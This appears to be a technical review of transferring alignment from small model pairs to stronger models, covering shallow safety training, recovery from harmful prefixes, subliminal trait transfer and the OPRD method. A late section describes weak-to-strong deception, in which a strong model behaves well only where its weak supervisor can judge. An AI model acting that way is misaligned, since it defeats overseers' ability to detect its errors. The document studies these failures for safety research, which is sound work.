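*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* addresses shallow safety training with recovery examples, in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. When the model was given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Its win rate on everyday instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, and it diverged more from the base model at later token positions.

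Lyu and colleagues argue that depth alone isn't enough, because a model can turn to harmful content even after a long refusal. They think safety training has to teach recovery at every position. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the original paper, likewise calls deep alignment necessary but not sufficient.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured the shift itself by position in 200 unsafe answers. They compared standard DPO with a version that moves from easy to hard examples in three stages and replaces the reference model after each stage. The table gives averages over three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each.

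| | Standard DPO | Staged DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift of unsafe tokens, positions 20 to 100 | −3.3 | −9.0 |
| Harmful answers to unfamiliar requests | 23.5% | 9.9% |

The average shift of −3.3 under standard DPO corresponds to making a token about 27 times less likely. But the unsafe answers came from the same dataset as the ones DPO had trained the models to avoid, so the measurement may partly reflect familiar wording. It also covers only the tokens in those answers, and a model could avoid them but still give harmful advice in different words. After a harmful start, the models trained with standard DPO still continued harmfully in 34% to 60% of cases, compared with 15% to 29% for staged DPO. A large negative shift deep in an unsafe answer is therefore not enough to show that the small model would recover.

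The size of the small model matters too. In single runs with Qwen3 models, staged DPO reduced harmful answers to unfamiliar requests by 29 percentage points at 8B, 13 at 4B and 1.6 at 1.7B. It is unclear how much of this benefit a small pair could pass on to a strong model. A developer who tries staged DPO should measure the shift from the original checkpoint, because measuring it from the last stage's reference model would leave out the changes made in the first two stages.

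Safety training can have its main effect after the very start of the output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies. The model's divergence from the untrained model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. If the small aligned model was trained this way but the strong model writes no assessment, the small pair would score text that lacks the part where training had the most effect.

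A model may represent information about harm that never affects its output probabilities. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from a model's internal state as the answer gets longer. The difference was clear only when the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn and read the internal state there. A log-probability shift captures this information only if the information changes which words the small model is likely to write.

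### What the strong model would learn

At positions where the shift is the same for every candidate token, the strong model's optimal distribution is the one it started with. Training at those positions would therefore not change whether it can recover from bad starts.

The next table shows invented shifts for two ten-token refusals. One small pair has shallow safety, and the other also trained on recovery examples.

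| Position | Refusal from the start | Shift, either pair | Refusal after a bad start | Shift, shallow pair | Shift, deeper pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | +2.5 | Sure | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | cannot | +1.1 | , | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | help | +0.2 | here | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | with | 0 | are | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | that | 0 | I | +0.1 | +2.5 |
| 6 | because | 0 | cannot | 0 | +0.6 |
| 7 | it | 0 | help | 0 | +0.1 |
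| 8 | is | 0 | with | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | dangerous | 0 | that | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | . | 0 | . | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | +3.8 | | −2.5 | +0.6 |

Both pairs teach the strong model to open with a refusal, and they look identical on ordinary requests. They differ at position 5 of the second answer. With the shallow pair, an answer that continued harmfully after "Sure, here are" would get a total of about −2.6, almost the same as the −2.5 for the answer that recovers. The strong model would learn to avoid the bad start but get almost no extra reward for recovering from it.

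Suppose the shallow training raised the small model's probability of "I" at that position from 0.02 to 0.022, and the deeper training raised it to 0.25. If the strong model starts at 0.01, its optimal probability of "I" with a strength coefficient of 1 is 1.1% for the shallow training and 14% for the deeper training. Lowering the coefficient to 0.5 raises these to 1.2% and 73%. A lower coefficient therefore amplifies a deep change but can't create one where the small model's training was shallow.

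Even a small pair with deeper safety training might produce a strong model whose safety training is shallow. WSPO compares only the totals for whole answers, so the strong model could match a total by changing only its probabilities for the first few tokens. Direct-OPD scores each position but uses only the strong model's 16 most likely tokens. If these are all harmful continuations and the small pair lowers them equally, their effects on training nearly cancel, and a refusal word outside the 16 hardly becomes more likely.

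Another problem with on-policy training is that once the strong model has learned to open with a refusal, it stops producing bad starts, so it no longer reaches the positions where the deeper pair could teach it to recover. The developer would have to supply partly written unsafe answers during training, as the recovery examples do, and this is easier with a fixed dataset.

### Short answers and selected positions

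Feng and colleagues cut training answers at about 2,000 tokens. This should rarely affect ordinary refusals, which are much shorter, but it could matter for a model that reasons at length before deciding whether to help. If the cut comes before the decision, the strong model gets no reward for the decision.

Position selection is more likely to make safety shallower. Keeping only the most divergent tenth of positions, as in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, leaves one position in a ten-token answer. In the invented example, suppose training lowered the small model's probability of "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.04. With all other tokens grouped as one, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is then 0.15 at the first position, compared with 0.07 at position 5 for the deeper pair. Selection would keep the first position and discard the recovery. In a 300-token answer, it would keep 30 positions and be more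 likely to include the recovery. For a safety transfer, a developer should start with all positions, or at least make sure the selection includes the points of recovery.

### How much direct evidence there is

The claim that the strong model inherits shallow safety training comes from a derivation, and the main transfer experiments don't test it. Zhu and colleagues state that they did not consider safety or honesty when designing the WSPO loss. They used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, but measured only how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those the dataset marks as preferred. Kumar and colleagues classified 87.2% of the rejected answers in the single-turn part of that dataset as safe. The preference labels often reflect helpfulness rather than safety, so winning these comparisons is weak evidence of safety. WSPO also raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's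 TruthfulQA score from 41.0 to 47.0, which is encouraging for honesty, but TruthfulQA doesn't test how a model handles harmful requests.

The 2026 methods were tested mainly on mathematics, code and instruction following, so they provide little evidence on this question. Liu and colleagues improved safety with correction during generation, and Huang and colleagues did so with a weight delta, but neither result shows how a strong model trained on a shift continues a response that has started badly. Fairness, robustness and privacy also need separate tests, because a high refusal rate is weak evidence of any of them.

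A transfer could also weaken the strong model's existing safety, even if it is meant to improve mathematics. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. A stronger constraint on the first five tokens kept the rate to 3.2% and barely affected the summaries. Gemma's rate hardly changed even without the constraint. A similar constraint might protect a strong model during a mathematics transfer, but in a safety transfer it would suppress the change the developer wants.

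### Traits that may come along unnoticed

A small pair might also pass on an unintended trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. For example, a teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those lists sometimes comes to favour cats too (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen and Gemma models, although the 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA.

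In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a channel much closer to an implicit reward. Their students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. Each list's score was the log-probability that a judge model assigned to it. The judge was the student's base model, with an instruction or fine-tuning that made it prefer one animal. The student never saw anything the judge wrote. For each run, a second run started from the same weights but had a judge that preferred a different animal.

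After 80 training steps, the preference had transferred to the student in 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, type of list and animals, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7% between the runs, and the largest by about 18%. Sampled answers changed in two of the twelve combinations tested, but neither change remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared.

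In one variation, Kim and Choi subtracted the score of the same model without the instruction, so the reward became the log-probability shift caused by the prompt. With this subtraction, the student's predictions moved only about a sixth as far, but the student still acquired the preference. For a pair of small models, subtracting the earlier checkpoint's score would therefore not remove a trait acquired during alignment.

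They then used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, with 40 pairs of runs in each of twelve combinations. At the final step, they detected transfer in six combinations, but in two of them the student moved away from the judge's preference. The student's implied choices changed by at most one percentage point where they followed the judge.

Transfer of a hidden trait seems to depend on a close match between judge and student. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, or in the 16 combinations they trained with 8B judges. A hidden trait is therefore probably a smaller risk than an open one, such as flattery, which ordinary prompts bring out and the shift can reward directly. However, Kim and Choi did not test a small judge with a larger student, the arrangement used in weak-to-strong transfer.

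### A test plan

Finding that the strong model's safety training is shallow would not by itself show that it inherited this from the small model, since direct safety training often produces the same result. The test needs two pairs of small models, with deeper safety training in one pair than in the other.

1. Train two copies of one small model for safety, adding recovery examples for only one of them. Choose checkpoints that refuse ordinary harmful requests about equally often.
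2. Measure each pair's shift and divergence by position on plain refusals, unsafe answers and refusals after a bad start. Include text by the strong model, and check how often each small model recovers from bad starts of different lengths.
3. Choose a strong model with little safety training. Measure its refusals, its recovery from the same bad starts, its needless refusals of harmless requests and its general ability.
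4. Train one copy of the strong model on each pair's shift, with the same prompts and strength coefficient. Train two more copies directly with the two safety recipes.
5. Repeat the measurements from step 3 on all four copies, and measure how far each has moved from the original strong model at every position.
6. To look for unintended traits, ask all the models about their preferences and manner, and compare the changes in the strong model with those in the small one.

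The training data should include some bad starts, or the test can't reveal the deeper pair's advantage. Results can also vary widely between training runs. On one safety test, the scores from Kumar and colleagues' three standard DPO runs with Qwen3-8B had a standard deviation of 10.3 points, so each version needs at least three runs. People should also check a sample of the automatic judgments.

| Result in the strong model | Most likely explanation |
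|---|---|
| Both transferred copies refuse ordinary requests, but only the one from the deeper pair recovers well | The strong model inherits the depth of the small pair's safety |
| Both transferred copies recover well | The strong model's own abilities make up for the shallow pair |
| Neither transferred copy recovers, but the copy trained directly with recovery examples does | The transfer method loses the deeper part of the shift |
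| None of the four copies recovers | The recovery training is too weak for this model, so the test can't settle the question |
| Both transferred copies refuse less often than the original | The transfer has damaged existing safety, whatever its depth |

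## Whether the strong model can go beyond what the small one knows

A transfer from a small pair would be of limited use if the strong model could only become as good as the models it learned from. When researchers report that it does better, they may mean any of three things:

- The strong model ends up better than the small one.
- The strong model ends up better than it was before the transfer.
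- The strong model improves on problems where the small model can't tell good answers from bad ones.

A strong model that learns from a small one can end up better than the small model but worse than before its own training. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, fine-tuned a 14B model on answers from a 0.5B model that solved 39.8% of a set of mathematics problems. The 14B model ended at about 49%, more than 20 points below its starting score. Conversely, the 8B model that Yu and colleagues trained improved at programming but stayed slightly below the 4B model it had learned from.

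Neither result shows whether the strong model improves on problems whose answers the small model cannot judge. Suppose a small pair ranks answers correctly on 70 of 100 problems and no better than chance on the other 30. If the strong model goes from 40 to 50 correct answers on the 70 and stays at 15 on the 30, its score rises from 55% to 65% without any improvement on the problems the pair cannot judge. These are also not the same as the problems a small model cannot solve, since it can sometimes recognize a solution that it could not have written.

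Improvement beyond the supervisor's judgement matters most when people train and oversee models more capable than they are. The trainers sometimes won't be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and they need to know how the model behaves in those cases.

### Why a weak model's change could be enough, and why it might not be

A strong model may be able to go beyond what the small one knows because a change can be in the right direction even if the model it came from is still poor. Suppose training raises a small model's probability of answering a problem correctly from 0.1 to 0.3. It still usually fails, but its odds of success have grown by a factor of about 3.9. A strong model that starts at 0.6 and applies the same factor reaches 0.85, whereas copying the small model would take it down to 0.3. Feng and colleagues similarly describe the small model as a place to discover a direction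 of improvement with little compute, and their method improved two models that were already better than the trained small one.

The argument against is that the shift contains only what the small model's training changed. If the small model never found an approach that works, its odds of using one stay the same, and so do the strong model's. Park and colleagues add that training only on the shift gives the strong model a fixed target, so more training can only bring it closer to that target. In their learning curves, W2S-OPD passed the trained small model's performance but then levelled off close to it.

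Theories of weak-to-strong learning explain how a strong model can surpass its weak supervisor. Awano and Suzuki analyzed two-layer networks and, according to Bao and colleagues, found that weak supervision brings out features the strong model had already learned in pretraining. In other analyses, the strong model corrects some of the supervisor's labels or extends correct labels to cases the supervisor does not cover.

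A strong model can easily correct for a supervisor's mistakes if they are random. If 20% of examples are mislabeled at random, the model can learn the rule that the other 80% follow. But Bao and colleagues point out that a weak supervisor's mistakes are concentrated on the problems it isn't competent to solve. These mistakes are much harder to correct, because if the supervisor mislabels every problem of one type, more examples of that type only reinforce the mistake. Most of this theory concerns training on labels, so it applies to log-probability shifts only by analogy.

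### On-Policy Reverse Distillation

Park and colleagues' answer to the fixed target is to keep a verifier in charge of the training and use the small pair only to speed it up. Their method, On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), works as follows:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each problem, and the verifier scores them.
2. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its score minus the average score for that problem.
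3. At every token of an answer, the advantage determines a gradient g. This is a list of numbers that says how far to raise or lower the raw score of each possible next token.
4. The two small checkpoints process the same text. Their shift, with its average subtracted and its length scaled to one, gives a direction d.
5. OPRD splits g into a component along d and a remainder at right angles to it. It multiplies the component by 1 + λ and leaves the remainder alone.
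6. The strong model updates its parameters with the result.

In symbols, the new gradient is

g + λ · (d · g) · d

where d · g measures how closely the two directions agree. The default λ is 0.5, so the component along the shift grows by half.

Suppose the strong model chooses among three tokens and writes C. The table shows how an advantage of +1 or −1 pushes each token's raw score.

| | A | B | C |
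|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Small pair's shift, minus its average | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Verifier's push, good answer | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.80 |
| OPRD's push, good answer | −0.83 | −0.30 | +1.13 |
| Verifier's push, bad answer | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.80 |
| OPRD's push, bad answer | +0.83 | +0.30 | −1.13 |

The small pair favours C in both cases. But if the verifier scores the answer poorly, OPRD pushes the strong model away from C harder than the verifier alone would. The verifier determines the sign of the update, and the pair only determines which part of it to enlarge.

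This symmetry applies only after a warm-up of 30 to 75 updates, during which Park and colleagues phase in the amplification of pushes that go against the shift. Early in training, even a correct answer may contain bad steps, and the verifier's score rewards them along with the good ones. When they amplified only the pushes against the shift from the start, accuracy fell to almost zero. Amplifying only the pushes that went with the shift brought fast gains, but then answers grew towards the length limit and accuracy declined.

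### Why OPRD adds no new stopping points

Training stops at a stationary point, where the update is zero. The two parts of g are at right angles, so they can't cancel each other, and their sum is zero only if both are zero. Multiplying one part by 1.5 doesn't change whether it is zero, so OPRD's update is zero exactly where the verifier's own update is zero.

It also never works against the verifier. The product of the old and new gradients is

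g · (new g) = |g|² + λ · (d · g)²

which is at least |g|². In the example it rises from 0.98 to 1.40. Adding the shift as a second reward has no such guarantee. Training could then stop where the verifier still favours a change but the shift pushes back equally hard.

The proof covers the raw scores of the tokens in one fixed answer. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, it does not extend to the network's parameters, because each parameter affects many tokens. If two tokens push a parameter by +1 and −1, the pushes cancel. If OPRD enlarges only the first push, to +1.5, the parameter moves by +0.5. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect that the small model will not limit the strong one, but it does not guarantee this.

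### The comparison from 4B to 8B

Park and colleagues compared OPRD with other methods by using 4B pairs to train Qwen3-8B models on three tasks: AIME 2024, logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars (Knights & Knaves), and a task that applies rules to strings of characters. The table gives accuracy in percent for most of these methods. Figures for the trained models are averages over the checkpoints at steps 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150.

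| Model or training method | AIME 2024 | Knights & Knaves | Strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 4B model | 42.50 | 57.50 | 32.00 | 44.00 |
| 8B model at the start | 25.63 | 11.00 | 3.00 | 13.21 |
| Direct-OPD | 35.04 | 49.20 | 29.20 | 37.81 |
| Verifier only | 46.63 | 54.20 | 35.50 | 45.44 |
| Copying the 4B model | 46.92 | 55.00 | 35.10 | 45.67 |
| W2S-OPD | 52.96 | 59.50 | 35.20 | 49.22 |
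| Verifier, with the 4B model writing some early answers | 60.54 | 63.40 | 38.70 | 54.21 |
| OPRD | 66.92 | 73.30 | 42.20 | 60.81 |

The two best methods both combine a verifier with help from the small model. OPRD scores 15 points higher than the verifier alone, which shows that the small model helps, even though the 8B model could have learned the tasks without it.

Direct-OPD scored lower than the verifier alone, which is harder to interpret because Feng and colleagues improved every model they tried. One difference is that these 8B models started far below the trained 4B models, so simple copying already helped them a lot. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Direct-OPD beat copying in the *Waypoint-OPD* comparison, where the strong models also started far behind.

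The borrowed settings probably matter more. Park and colleagues used Direct-OPD's published rule for the strength coefficient, which starts at 2.5 and changes by 1% per update. Even if the coefficient fell at every step, it would still be above 1.8 at step 30 and above 1 at step 90. Three of the five checkpoints in the average therefore come from a period when a strong penalty was holding the model back. W2S-OPD, which uses the same shift at a fixed strength of 1, scored 11 points higher. Most of Direct-OPD's deficit may come from how strongly it applied the shift rather than from a lack of information in the shift.

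Long training answers may also have hurt Direct-OPD. The default limit in these experiments was 20,480 tokens for mathematics and 8,192 for the puzzles, and the description of the Direct-OPD runs mentions no exception. Feng and colleagues got their best results with answers of about 2,000 tokens.

Averaging over checkpoints also favors methods that learn quickly. A method that reaches 60% by step 30 and stays there averages 60%, while one that climbs steadily from 20% to 60% averages 40%, though both end at 60%. This affects the verifier-only result too, so the 15-point gap partly reflects how fast the models learned.

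The AIME gain may also overstate what the 8B model learned. Park and colleagues suspect that longer answers can bring back some of the reasoning that Qwen3 normally does in thinking mode. They therefore repeated the mathematics experiment with base models, where this effect is weaker. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 15.0% to 20.9% with the verifier alone and to 24.3% with OPRD. The ranking stayed the same, but OPRD's lead shrank to 3.4 points.

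OPRD still requires reinforcement learning on the strong model, which Direct-OPD was meant to avoid. OPRD reached the trained small model's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than verifier-only training, but each update took about 12% longer. OPRD is the better choice for a developer who has a verifier and the budget to train the strong model with it. Direct-OPD is still worth trying when the budget covers only a short transfer.

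### A small model that fails most of the time

The small model's step-60 checkpoint solved only 29.0% of the Knights & Knaves puzzles, but its shift helped the strong 8B model improve from 11% to about 88%.

However, the verifier had the correct answer to every training puzzle, so the small pair did not have to identify which of the strong model's answers were good. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method works when the supervisor can't check the answers. Park and colleagues also measured the angle between the shift and the verifier's gradient during training on these puzzles. It moved towards 90 degrees, where OPRD has nothing to amplify. The pair mainly helped the strong model early in training, and more and more of its later learning came from the verifier.

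OPRD also can't help if every answer to a problem gets the same score, because the verifier's gradient is then zero. In a test with a 1.7B model that rarely produced a valid answer, OPRD stayed below 20%, while copying an 8B model reached 40.5%. That student was smaller than its teacher, but a strong model could face the same obstacle on hard enough problems.

### How weak the teacher may be

Bao and colleagues studied the limits of weak teachers when the transfer itself uses no verifier. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then paired each trained model as teacher with each untrained one as student. In all 25 pairs, the student copied the teacher through on-policy distillation. For 17 pairs, they also trained on the teacher's shift, with a strength coefficient of 1.

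Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student's best score was higher than the teacher's. The next table shows the gains of the 14B model, which started at about 73%.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Gain from copying | Gain from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 39.8% | 5.1 points | 6.7 points |
| 1.5B | 63.6% | 9.3 points | 9.9 points |
| 3B | 73.6% | 10.6 points | 11.4 points |

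A 0.5B teacher that failed on most problems still improved a student that already solved almost three quarters of them. But a 14B teacher raised the same student's score by about 14.5 points, more than twice the gain from the 0.5B teacher. Training the student directly with reinforcement learning also beat every transfer from a smaller teacher.

These are the best scores during each run. Accuracy fell most clearly after its peak with the smallest teacher. In every run where accuracy fell, the teacher's reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only that reward would have trained past the best checkpoint.

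Bao and colleagues summarize the results of copying in a formula for the student's remaining error, the share of problems it still gets wrong at its peak:

student's error ≈ 0.97 · S^(−0.30) · T^0.27 · (teacher's error)^0.95

S and T are the sizes of the student and the teacher in billions of parameters, and the formula applies to teachers no larger than the student. For a 7B student and the 1.5B teacher, which has an error of 36.4%, the formula gives a student error of about 23%. The measured error was 22.5%.

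Since the exponent of T is positive, a smaller teacher is better than a larger one with the same accuracy. To check this, the researchers stopped the 3B model's training early, at 66.0%, slightly above the 1.5B model's final 63.6%. The 7B student reached 73.8% with the 3B teacher and 77.5% with the 1.5B one. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will teach. How much it changed during training may matter more, as Fu and colleagues also found.

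The study tests one model family on mathematics, with one run per pair and answers of at most 2,048 tokens. It records only average scores, which can't show whether the 14B model improved on problems the 0.5B model couldn't judge.

In *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to test whether the strong model can go beyond what the small one knows, although they studied teachers larger than their students. Before training, they had an 8B teacher and a 1.7B student answer each of 7,496 problems eight times, then sorted the problems by which model succeeded more often. The teacher did better on 43.5% of the problems and the student on 7.7%. For a transfer from a small pair, a developer could instead sort problems by whether the shift ranks the strong model's correct answers above its wrong ones, then measure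 the gain in each group with fresh answers. The developer would use the verifier only to evaluate the result.

### Good behaviour only where the supervisor is knowledgeable

A strong model could also behave well in areas its supervisor knows about and badly in others. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) calls this weak-to-strong deception. The researchers tested for it with models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B. They fine-tuned a weak model on 4,000 human judgements about which of two answers was less harmful, had it label another 4,000 pairs, and trained a strong model on those labels.

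In some runs, the strong model was also trained towards a conflicting goal. It either got an extra reward for leaning towards the harmful answer or trained on 4,000 examples of helpfulness. A conflicting goal normally lowers accuracy on harmlessness somewhat, and these runs tested where the new mistakes would occur.

Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on human labels, it chose the right answer with at least 75% confidence. They then took the cases that the strong model got right without the conflicting goal and wrong with it. The deception score is the share of these cases that the strong model knew and the weak model did not. For example, if the conflict caused 100 new mistakes and 30 were on cases that only the strong model knew, the score would be 0.3.

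When the models learned to score answers, the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap in ability between the weak and strong models widened. The same pattern appeared when the models were trained directly on preferences, where the training data included which answer the weak model preferred but not how confident it was.

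A wider gap also leaves more cases that only the strong model knows, so the deception score would rise somewhat even if the mistakes were spread at random. Yang and colleagues checked this for one weak model and found that the score rose faster than the share of such cases. They conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The weak model's labels are least reliable where it is ignorant, so a conflicting goal can easily override them there even if the strong model has no idea what the weak model knows. The paper acknowledges a similar ambiguity in its runs without a conflicting goal, where wrong labels alone might explain the result. Training only on the weak model's correct, confident labels did not reduce the deception scores, which counts against wrong labels as the full explanation. But this filtering also removed most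 of the training examples from the area where the weak model was ignorant, so the strong model still had little guidance there.

The pattern would be dangerous in a transfer of safety training even if the strong model had no intent to deceive. Suppose the strong model trains on one shift for safety and another for helpfulness. If the small safety model recognizes a request as harmful, refusing might get +3 from the safety shift and −1 from the helpfulness shift, for a total of +2. If the small model doesn't recognize that a request is harmful, the safety shift is 0 and the total is −1. The strong model would learn to comply with the second request, even if it understood the danger. This is an extrapolation, since Yang and colleagues trained on labels, not shifts.

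As a remedy, they had the weak model train an intermediate model, which then supervised the strong one. This improved accuracy and lowered the deception scores, though not to zero. Bao and colleagues later tried similar chains with on-policy distillation in mathematics and found no benefit. A chain from 0.5B through every size to 14B reached 76.8%, versus 77.7% for direct transfer. They did not measure where the mistakes occurred, so an intermediate model might still help with safety even if it doesn't raise accuracy.

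### When no verifier exists

OPRD's calculations work with any score, so a developer could replace the verifier with a reward model trained on human preferences. The strong model would then stop improving once further changes no longer raised its score from the reward model, and it would learn whatever mistakes the reward model makes. OPRD might also make those mistakes worse. Park and colleagues warn that it amplifies any irrelevant tendency that the score and the small pair share, and they saw this with answer length on the Color Cube puzzle. A reward model and a small pair trained on the same preference data would probably share many such tendencies, including favoring flattery or a confident tone. Training them on separate data would reduce this risk.

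When human raters can't judge an answer, their ratings have the same weakness as a small model. A weak supervisor may be able to do more by writing critiques. Bao and colleagues describe a method by Jin and colleagues in which a weak model criticizes the strong model's answers, and the strong model learns from the revisions it writes in response. The critic still has to notice that something is wrong, but it doesn't have to supply the correct answer, because the strong model can use its own knowledge to act on the criticism.

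Without a verifier, it is also hard to know when to stop training. Bao and colleagues could find the best checkpoint because their test problems had known answers. For honesty or good judgement, a developer should prefer a short transfer with a high strength coefficient, because a mistake that human raters miss grows with both the length of training and the strength of the shift.

Some parts of safety can be checked automatically. A program can verify that an agent did not delete a protected file or send a password to an outsider, and a developer could use OPRD with such checks. These checks cover clearly defined actions, but detecting subtly misleading advice would still depend on the small pair and on people's judgement.
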